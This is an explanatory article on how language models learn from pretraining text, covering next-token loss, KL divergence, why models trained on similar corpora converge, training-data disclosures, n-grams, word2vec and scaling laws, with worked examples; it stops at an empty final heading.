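# What language models learn from pretraining data and why their abilities converge

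## How a language model learns from text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers have a model predict the next piece of text trillions of times across a very large body of writing, called the corpus. Models learn facts, grammar, programming languages and ways of solving problems that nobody programmed into them, along with errors that follow from the text. Models from rival companies also come to resemble one another, partly because of this prediction task.

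### Tokens, parameters and one training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word such as "unhelpfulness" might be split into three or four. The full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

The model is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Small research models have millions of parameters, and many commercial models have hundreds of billions. The model takes the tokens so far as input and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Before training, the parameters are random, and every token gets about the same probability.

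Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", and the text so far is "The cat slept on the". An untrained model gives all three a score of 0, so each has a probability of 1/3. The next word in the corpus is "mat". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word, here −log₂(1/3), or 1.58 bits. A training step calculates the slope of the loss for each score, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that score rose slightly. With natural logarithms, the slope is the model's probability minus 1 for the true word, and the model's probability for any other word. That gives −0.67 for "mat" and +0.33 for each of the other two. The step then moves each score a small way in the opposite direction to its slope. If each score moves by 0.3 times its slope, the scores become 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the probabilities become 0.40,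 0.30 and 0.30, and the loss on "mat" falls to 1.31 bits.

A real model computes its scores from its parameters, so training can change the scores only by changing the parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the calculation to find the slope for every parameter. Each training step averages these slopes over a large batch of text, often millions of tokens, and then adjusts all the parameters slightly at once. The correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the text, so no human has to label anything.

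### Why the lowest loss is the distribution of the text

Now suppose that across the whole corpus "mat" follows this phrase half the time, and "sofa" and "roof" a quarter each. Some training steps raise the score of "mat" and others lower it. The average slope for "mat" is the model's probability for the word minus 0.5, so it is zero only when that probability is 0.5. Likewise, the average slopes for "sofa" and "roof" are zero only when their probabilities are 0.25. Training settles when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text.

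The general result takes a few lines. Write p for the probabilities in the text and q for the model's. The expected loss is

L = −Σ p log q

Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits it in two:

L = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next word is even to someone who knows the true proportions. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can shrink only the second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the text. This divergence is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, so Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = 0. It is zero only when q equals p.

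Here are five possible models of the cat sentence, with losses in bits:

| Model | mat | sofa | roof | Expected loss | Entropy | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the text | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Even | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 0.08 |
| Leans to sofa | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.66 | 1.50 | 0.16 |
| Leans to roof | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.66 | 1.50 | 0.16 |
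| Overconfident | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 0.32 |

The overconfident model correctly ranks the most likely word first, but it still scores worse than the model that has learned nothing, because half the time the next word is one it gave only a 10% probability. No model can average below 1.50 bits in this example. The score for a whole corpus is the average of these sums over all contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs.

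### Why two models approach each other, and why they stop short

The minimum loss depends on the text, not the model, so two models flexible enough to reach it would make identical predictions, whatever their internal design. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) starts from this ideal case and measures how far real models fall short of it.

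Two models can have the same excess loss and still differ a lot from each other. The sofa-leaning and roof-leaning models in the table both have a loss 0.16 bits above the minimum, yet the divergence between them is 0.60 bits. A small excess loss does limit how much two models can disagree. By Pinsker's inequality, a model with divergence D from the text (in natural-log units) misplaces at most √(D/2) of its probability, so two such models differ by at most twice that. The limit for this pair is 0.47, and the actual difference is 0.30. Because of the square root, halving the limit requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

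Three things keep real models from reaching the minimum loss. First, a model of finite size can't hold a separate set of probabilities for every context, so it has to approximate, and two models may do so differently. Second, the data are finite, and most long passages occur only once, which gives little evidence about what other tokens could have come next. Memorising the corpus would give the lowest loss on it, but the useful target is the process that produced the text, and many different guesses about that process fit the same sample. Third, developers stop training while the model still has traces of its random starting parameters and the order of the training text. Formulas called scaling laws predict how the loss falls as model size, data and computing power grow.

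Fehlauer and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open research models with several training runs at each size. The runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the text. The team compared five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, by computing the KL divergence between their predictions on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. For about the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly even probabilities, and little changed. Their predictions then moved sharply together until about step 256, as the models learned how common each word is while mostly ignoring context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context and their predictions moved sharply apart, even though loss was still falling at every size. After that, the larger models slowly came back together, but the smallest models did not and finished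 about as far apart as they had started.

Agreement varied by type of word, which the average doesn't show. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens they ended further apart than before training, though the starting agreement means little because it was measured before the models had learned anything. This difference between frequent and rare tokens fits the finite-data explanation. The trend with size gives some support to the idea that bigger models converge, but 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and all these runs used the same corpus and design, unlike models from rival developers.

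Even then, accidents during training can affect the finished model. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the finished 410-million-parameter Pythia runs and found two that were very different from the others. Both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

### What the corpora contain

How strongly the argument applies to commercial models depends on how much text they share. The largest shared source is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit collects and updates. Developers filter it heavily and usually add Wikipedia, books, computer code and scientific papers.

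Several open corpora draw on overlapping sources. C4, from Google, and FineWeb-Edu, from the company Hugging Face, are both selections from Common Crawl; for FineWeb-Edu, a classifier picked out pages that looked educational. The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, and Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, mix filtered web pages with papers, code, books and encyclopedia text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is more restrictive, with 8 terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under an open licence. Corpora that share a source can still contain different pages, because each team chose its own crawl dates and filters, and two filters can keep quite different parts of the same archive.

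Outsiders know much less about closed developers, which publish neither their models' parameters nor their data. The EU's AI Act was meant to improve this by obliging every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The obligation is enforceable from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template for the summary covers the data's size within broad ranges, all large public datasets, and the top 10% of scraped web domains. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used in a given modality, such as text or images (datos.gob.es, the Spanish government's open-data portal, 2025).

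The published summaries give little detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the top range, which has no upper limit. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it describes the sites OpenAI crawled by category, such as "legal and government resources". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same size range. It names Common Crawl and unspecified datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, and says some text came from physical works the company had acquired. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Muse Spark, also gives more than 10 trillion tokens. It names no outside dataset but mentions public Facebook and Instagram posts. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini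 3 Pro family, also names no outside dataset.

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) grades these documents. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it complained that most providers don't say which version of Common Crawl they used, and that none lists the specific websites it crawled. Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. AIAL gave the French developer Pleias top marks for its open models, and gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary. In January, OpenAI and Anthropic had made similarly general filings under a Californian disclosure law, according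 to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

The EU rule has added first-hand confirmation that OpenAI and Anthropic both use Common Crawl, and that they and Meta train on text in the same open-ended size range. Shared data remains a very plausible cause of resemblance between commercial models, but outsiders can't calculate from these documents what percentage of the text is shared or how much of the resemblance it explains.

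### Base models and post-training

A base model has been through pretraining only, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", it may answer, or it may continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because quiz sheets list one question after another. Chatbots have also gone through post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

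The distinction matters for the argument about the minimum. Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the same loss but changes the text, so the model is now trained to match the example answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model to get a high score instead of matching the proportions in the corpus, although developers often add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. Two chatbots may therefore resemble each other because of their pretraining text, similar post-training, or distillation, in which one learns from the other's outputs.

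The EU summaries are of little use for separating these causes. Google lists its post-training data separately, as instruction, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data, but Anthropic counts the prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning as part of its text corpus. OpenAI reports using synthetic text from its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and from unnamed third-party models, but does not say at which stage.

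### Four meanings of "converge"

Researchers use the word "converge" for several findings that can come apart, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

Models can converge in the sense that they have similar test scores. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly have converged in this sense, even if they fail on entirely different questions.

Two models can also give the same wrong answers. Error agreement is the share of questions, among those both models get wrong, on which they pick the same wrong answer. It needs a chance baseline, which is the agreement expected from unrelated models. On questions with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will still match a third of the time.

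A third usage concerns open questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a poem or a shop name. Similar answers across models, or across repeated runs of one model, are called homogeneity. Predicting the text perfectly produces little homogeneity. Two models that match the cat sentence's probabilities exactly, and draw their next word at random from them, will choose the same word only 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²). If both are overconfident in the way the table shows, they will do so 66% of the time. A high rate of repetition may therefore come from models producing less variety than their training text contains.

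Finally, models can have similar representations, the lists of numbers they compute internally for an input. The loss does not directly constrain these lists. Reordering a network's internal units, along with the connections between them, changes the lists but leaves the predictions exactly the same. Comparing representations therefore requires a measure that ignores such reorderings, and the choice of measure can change how similar two models appear.

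## What counting words can teach (1948 to 2013)

Predicting text from counts is much older than neural networks. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to show how far a few simple statistics go towards imitating English. He generated strings of text by chance, using 26 letters and a space, and brought in more of the statistics of English each time:

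| What the next letter or word depends on | Start of a sample |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, all letters equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| How common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| The previous letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE |
| The previous two letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| The previous word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

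He needed only a book to make most of these samples. To add to the one in which each letter depended on the letter before it, he opened the book at random, read until he found the last letter he had written, and copied the letter after it. Then he turned to another page and repeated this. Shannon noticed that his samples resembled English over stretches about twice as long as those his statistics covered. He stopped at pairs of words because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work.

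A sequence of n words is an n-gram, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it. With n = 3, the probability of "mat" after "The cat slept on the" is the number of times "on the mat" occurs in the corpus, divided by the number of times "on the" occurs. The word "cat" has no effect on this prediction. A larger n would include it, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words already allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and many valid longer ones never occur in any corpus. A common fix is to back off, which means using the count for a shorter sequence, with a penalty, when the longer one is missing.

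### How predictable English is

The previous section showed that no model's expected loss can fall below the entropy of the text. Shannon tried to estimate that minimum in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each symbol is lowers this to 4.03 bits. Knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.1. There were no published tables for longer sequences, so Shannon relied on a person's predictions instead.

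The person guessed the next letter of an unfamiliar passage, and kept guessing until they got it right. Shannon recorded only the number of guesses for each letter. Someone with exactly the same guessing habits could rebuild the passage from those numbers, so the numbers must carry as much information as the text. If q₁ is the share of letters found on the first guess, q₂ the share found on the second, and so on, the entropy per letter lies between these limits:

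Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

With no letters known, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. With the previous 100 letters known, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, which put the limits at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. These figures are rough because the samples were small and the lower limit strictly holds only for a perfect guesser, although Shannon argued that it was still safe. Even so, the drop from 3.1 bits to around 1 is large, and shows that much of the predictability of English comes from vocabulary, grammar and subject matter that short letter counts miss.

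### Words that keep similar company

Another weakness of n-gram models is that they treat every word as unrelated to every other, so a thousand sentences about an "oculist" don't improve their predictions about an "eye-doctor".

Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, used "oculist" and "eye-doctor" to explain what is now called the distributional hypothesis, that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The two words fit into almost all the same sentences, apart from ones like "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" fits into some of these sentences, but not, for example, ones about having one's eyes examined. Harris proposed that how much two words differ in meaning corresponds roughly to how much their contexts differ. Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, expressed a similar idea, "You shall know a word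 by the company it keeps". In his account, part of the meaning of "cow" is that it occurs with "milk", whereas "tigress" does not.

Brunila and LaViolette argue in *What company do words keep?* (2022) that Harris and Firth held quite different theories, although textbooks usually credit them with the same one. Harris looked only at relations between linguistic forms. Firth also counted the situation as context, including the people present, the objects around them and the effect of what they said. A model trained only on text gets the linguistic context Harris studied but very little of the situational context Firth included. The distributional hypothesis also has obvious exceptions. For example, "hot" and "cold" appear in very similar sentences but have opposite meanings.

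### Measuring association

To use the idea on a corpus, one needs a number for how strongly two words go together. Raw counts are no good, because "the" occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Mohammad and Hirst, in *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness*, trace to a 1961 work by Fano, corrects for this by comparing the actual count with the one expected by chance:

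PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Suppose a corpus yields 1,000,000 pairs of neighbouring words. "Strong" occurs in 1,000 of them, "tea" in 500, and both in 50. If the words were independent, they would occur together 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 times on average. They occur together 100 times as often, so their PMI is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. A PMI of zero means that two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

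*Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) suggested using such a measure to work out whether a smudged word in a scanned text is "farm" or "form". The word is probably "farm" if its neighbours are "federal" and "credit", and probably "form" if they are "some" and "of". Association counts can also distinguish near-synonyms. McCallum's lecture slides describe Church and Hanks's analysis of "strong" and "powerful": a strong supporter is committed, whereas a powerful one can change things.

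PMI is unreliable for rare words. In the same corpus, two words that each occur once, and happen to occur together, have a PMI of log₂(1,000,000), or nearly 20 bits, based on a single sentence. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, so many applications replace negative values with zero.

### word2vec

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers) for each word. It became popular partly because its vectors could be used to solve analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". This looked rather mysterious, because nobody had built in anything about royalty or gender.

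word2vec works by learning to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from fake ones. Each word has one vector for when it is the main word and another for when it is a neighbour. For every real pair in the corpus, the program makes k fake pairs by drawing neighbours at random, roughly according to how common they are. The score for a pair is the dot product of its two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training raises the scores of real pairs and lowers those of fake ones.

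For "strong" and "tea", with k = 5, the program sees 50 real pairs and about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 fake ones. Write s for the score and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for the probability the model gives to the pair being real. The loss from this pair is

−50 ln σ(s) − 2.5 ln σ(−s)

which is lowest when σ(s) = 50/52.5. That happens when eˢ = 20, the ratio of real pairs to fake ones. The same calculation for any pair gives s = PMI − log k, with both terms in natural logarithms. This is the result that Levy and Goldberg (2014) published in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. The ideal scores form a huge table with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour, in which every cell holds the pair's PMI minus a constant. word2vec never writes this table down, but its training amounts to factorising it, which means finding two much narrower tables whose product comes close to the full one.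 For 100,000 words the full table has 10 billion cells, while two sets of 300-number vectors hold 60 million numbers. There isn't room to store each cell separately, so words with similar rows end up with similar vectors.

Analogies follow from the table too. PMI(x, y) can be rewritten as log₂ [P(y | x) / P(y)], so subtracting the row for "queen" from the row for "king" leaves, for every neighbour y,

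log₂ [P(y | king) / P(y | queen)]

Suppose "he" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and four times as common near "man" as near "woman". Both differences are 2 bits in the "he" column. If the ratios also match in every other column, king − queen equals man − woman exactly, which rearranges to king − man + woman = queen. In real text the ratios match only roughly. The usual analogy test is also easier because it excludes the three input words as answers.

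Levy and Goldberg found that the rows of a PMI table, used directly as word vectors with low values set to zero, did better than word2vec on two word-similarity tasks and one of two analogy tasks. When they compressed the table into short vectors with singular value decomposition, a standard method, the results were at least as good as word2vec's on similarity but worse on analogies. They guessed that word2vec does better on analogies because it fits the cells for common word pairs more closely. So the counts contain the analogies, but how well the short vectors capture them depends on the compression method.

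Co-occurrence can also produce other shapes. Suppose the PMI between two names of months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, and falls as the gap grows, with December next to January. Apart from a constant, the two strongest patterns in the twelve-by-twelve table of PMI values are a sine wave and a cosine wave over the year. Using just those two as coordinates puts the months in order around a circle, although nothing in the method refers to a calendar. The table doesn't determine the individual numbers in each month's vector, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product the same. Two runs on similar text can therefore give "March" quite different numbers and still put it between February and April. Researchers face a harder form of this problem when they ask whether the representations of large models converge.

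### How much of a large model's behaviour counts explain

word2vec gives "bank" one vector, whether the sentence is about rivers or money. A large language model computes a new representation for each occurrence from the words before it, so one might expect simple counts to say little about its predictions. They actually say quite a lot.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and their training data came from two corpora, the Pile and OpenWebText. Most were transformers, the standard design for commercial models, in which the calculation at each position can draw directly on every earlier position. The researchers also trained small models of two other designs,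 Mamba and RWKV, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead. They tried to predict the log probability each model gave to each word in web sentences absent from the training data, using only the word's frequency, its probability under a 5-gram model, and the similarity between its vector and the average vector of the words before it.

At its peak, a weighted sum of these three explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The peak came during a short period early in training, when the models had learned word frequencies and not much else. The share then fell sharply but never dropped below half, even for the largest models. Half is still a lot for three such crude measures. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier studies that found parts of some transformers devoted to particular n-grams or word pairs, but the fit doesn't mean that a model works by looking up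 n-grams.

All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first followed word frequency, then best matched the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on up to five words, the longest the team tested. Larger models moved further from the short-sequence statistics than smaller ones did. Even late in training, the models gave common words too much probability relative to the 5-gram counts.

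The design of the network made little difference. The team gave the transformer, Mamba and RWKV models the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onwards the correlation between their log probabilities was at least 0.93, whether the models differed in random seed or in design. Replacing the n-gram counts from a model's own corpus with counts from the other corpus barely changed the fit either. This suggests that two commercial developers could get similar word statistics from different documents. The evidence is limited, though, because both corpora are largely English, the Pile includes a later version of OpenWebText, and the Mamba and RWKV models were small and saw only about 2 billion tokens. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the prediction task itself may be the decisive cause of the phases, but their experiment can't clearly separate the task from the statistics that English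 texts share.

A correlation of 0.93 also suggests a closer match than there is. Fehlauer and colleagues, whose Pythia runs diverged once they began to use context, point out that correlations can hide real differences. Two models that both predict from word frequency alone would have a correlation of nearly 1, even if one were much more confident than the other. Almost any model gives "the" a high probability and "oculist" a low one, which is enough to raise the correlation. The KL divergence they used compares the full set of probabilities, so it detects this kind of difference.

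The Pythia runs agreed most on frequent words and function words, which depend less on the details of the context and appear often in the corpus. The runs diverged much more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence more probability than an ungrammatical one. So models agree most reliably on the part of language that counting captures best.

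Word counts are little help in completing a sentence like "Anna lent Ben her ticket, he gave it back, and the person holding it now is". Both names may be equally common and equally similar to the context, and no corpus is likely to contain the whole sequence. The right answer depends on who did what, and averaging the word vectors discards that information. Michaelov and colleagues found that the three measures' ability to predict the models' behavior declined most in the largest models late in training, when those models also began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks.

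## How next-word prediction came to teach many tasks (2018 to 2022)

In 2018, developers usually trained a translation or question-answering system on labelled examples of its task, even if they had first pretrained it on ordinary text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next token of web pages. They then tested it on tasks like these without first training it on labelled examples.

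"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" (2019) argued that an example of a task can be written as a line of text. For translation, the line could be a request to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and then the same sentence in French. Training a translator on such lines lowers the loss on only the tokens of the French sentence. Training a language model lowers the loss on every token, including those, so a model that reached the minimum loss for the whole text would also reach the minimum for translation.

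Ordinary web pages happen to contain examples of tasks such as translation. The training corpus, WebText, held about 8 million pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. On one page, someone who hates the word "perfume" says it is "somewhat better in French: 'parfum'". To give "parfum" a high probability, a model has to translate "perfume" into French.

Arithmetic is an even clearer example. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the text "2534 + 7261 =". A model that has learned only word statistics can predict that a number comes next, probably one with four digits. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 9,000 four-digit numbers, its loss on the answer is 13.1 bits. A model that can add gives 9795 a probability close to 1 and has almost no loss. Memorising answers is a poor substitute for adding, because there are 81 million ordered pairs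 of four-digit numbers.

GPT-2 had learned some tasks much better than others. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems trained on the test's 127,000 example questions. It correctly answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions, though the smallest model in the study answered less than 1%. When the team added "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 wrote something like a summary, but its summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the article. The score fell by 6.4 points without the cue, so the cue did help GPT-2 summarize.

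Translation was the most surprising result, because the team had deliberately removed non-English pages. About 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than other researchers used to train translation systems without paired examples. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English and 5 from English to French. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 from French to English. Copying explains little of GPT-2's performance overall. On average, only 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in the language-modelling tests also appeared in WebText, and the overlap raised scores only slightly.

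OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters, was much stronger evidence that next-word prediction can teach many tasks. It could learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters, an ability now called in-context learning. Given such examples, it translated French into English better than earlier systems trained without paired translations. It also got nearly all two-digit additions right but most five-digit ones wrong, so it hadn't learned a fully general method of adding.

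### How loss falls with size and data

GPT-3 was so large partly because of a result that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the same year in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They reported that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, so each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. They also advised developers with more computing power to use most of it for bigger models rather than more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) blames this advice on the team's use of unfinished training runs.

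Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion. They described the loss with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so it estimates the entropy of the text. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^b is the loss added because the data is finite. A and B set the size of these terms, and a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

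*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the formula to 217 of these training runs. With N in millions and D in billions, it gives E = 1.905, A = 4.00, a = 0.351, B = 1.05 and b = 0.459. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss in natural-log units is

1.905 + 4.00/70,000^0.351 + 1.05/1,400^0.459 = 1.905 + 0.080 + 0.038 = 2.023

This is the loss of a model that gives every true next token a probability of 13%. The same constants allow some comparisons, with small differences due to rounding:

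| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.080 | 0.038 | 2.023 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.049 | 0.072 | 2.026 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.062 | 0.028 | 1.995 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 0.080 | 0.013 | 1.997 |

Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the first two models in the table need the same computing power. They are close to two real models, Chinchilla and Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, to compare it with DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about a quarter as much data. The table predicts almost equal losses, but Chinchilla did clearly better on a wide range of tests. The fit probably understates the value of data at this scale, because Chinchilla used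 almost 600 times as much computing power as the largest run used to fit these constants.

The formula gives the best split between model size and data for a fixed amount of computing power, C. Adding 1% more parameters then means using 1% less data, so the size penalty falls by a% and the data penalty rises by b%. At the best split the two changes cancel, so a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. Since D is proportional to C/N, the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both grow as the square root of C, so developers should double the data whenever they double the model. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended this equal scaling, and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that 20 was also close to the best ratio on the Pile, a different corpus from the one used for Chinchilla.

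In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the data from the published plots and found that the formula, with its original constants, fitted the data badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had added error. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit agrees with two other methods from the 2022 paper, which supports the advice on splitting computing power.

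Researchers still use the formula widely, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), but many developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 ratio. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computing power, but doesn't account for the computing power needed to run the finished model. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the recommended amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). In the table, a model of that size trained on that many tokens has almost the same predicted loss as one with twice the parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens. The smaller model needs about 2.7 times as much computing power to train, but about half as much to generate each token.

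### Why loss might follow a power law

The formula describes the curve but doesn't explain it. Michaud and colleagues offer an explanation in which models learn separate skills or facts, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some help predict far more tokens than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

To derive the curve, number the skills from the most to the least used. Suppose that each token needs at most one skill, and that a share p_k of tokens needs skill k, where

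p_k = k^−(s+1) / Z

Here s is a positive number and Z makes the shares add up to 1. With s = 1, for example, skill 10 comes up a hundredth as often as skill 1. Suppose also that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount, g, on the tokens that need it. A model with the first n skills then has a loss above the minimum only because of the skills it lacks:

L − E = g(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (g/Z) ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(s+1) dk = (g/sZ) n^−s

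Learning a new skill suddenly lowers the loss on a few tokens, but averaged over thousands of skills, the loss falls smoothly as a power law. If every skill takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/c skills. Replacing n with N/c shows that the loss above the minimum falls as N^−s, so the exponent a in the scaling law equals s.

Suppose that data is the limiting factor and that learning a skill takes t examples. A corpus of D tokens contains D·p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill learned is skill n, where D·p_n = t. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(s+1)), and the loss above the minimum falls as D^−(s/(s+1)). Under this model, b = a/(a+1), which is always smaller than a.

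### Tests of the skills model

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task that meets these assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with s = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all of them fell smoothly. Even on this task, the average loss fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29, because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected.

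The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size, as expected if predicting the token takes a single skill. On most, it fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many skills, but this makes the theory hard to test, because many small drops together look like a smooth decline. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

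They also looked for the skills in the smallest Pythia model. For 10,000 tokens that it predicted well, they calculated how changing each parameter would affect the loss on each token. Then they grouped tokens with similar results, assuming that these relied on the same part of the model. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. When the groups were ranked from largest to smallest, their sizes fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, close to the −1.08 that the theory predicted from Pythia's scaling exponent of 0.083. However, the margin of error was at least 0.2, and on the artificial task the method gave −1.1 when the true answer was −1.4.

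The predicted value is questionable because the exponent of 0.083 describes the whole loss, while the derivation concerns only the loss above the minimum. Subtracting the minimum makes the exponent much larger, as in the Chinchilla fit, where it is 0.351. An exponent of that size would predict −1.35, which fits the measurement just as well, so the grouping can't confirm the theory's numbers.

The prediction for data is even further off with the constants above. If a is 0.351, b should be 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.459, which is larger than a when it should be smaller. Michaud and colleagues had thought the original 2022 exponents slightly favoured their theory, but warned that published exponents were too messy to settle the question.

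Other theories predict power laws without assuming separate skills. In one that Michaud and colleagues describe, a network with more parameters approximates a smooth surface more finely, and the exponent depends on how many dimensions the data have. The skills model is appealing because it connects the curve to particular abilities, but there is no strong evidence from real language models for its numbers or for its assumption that learning comes in separate pieces.

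### Whether models learn skills in the same order

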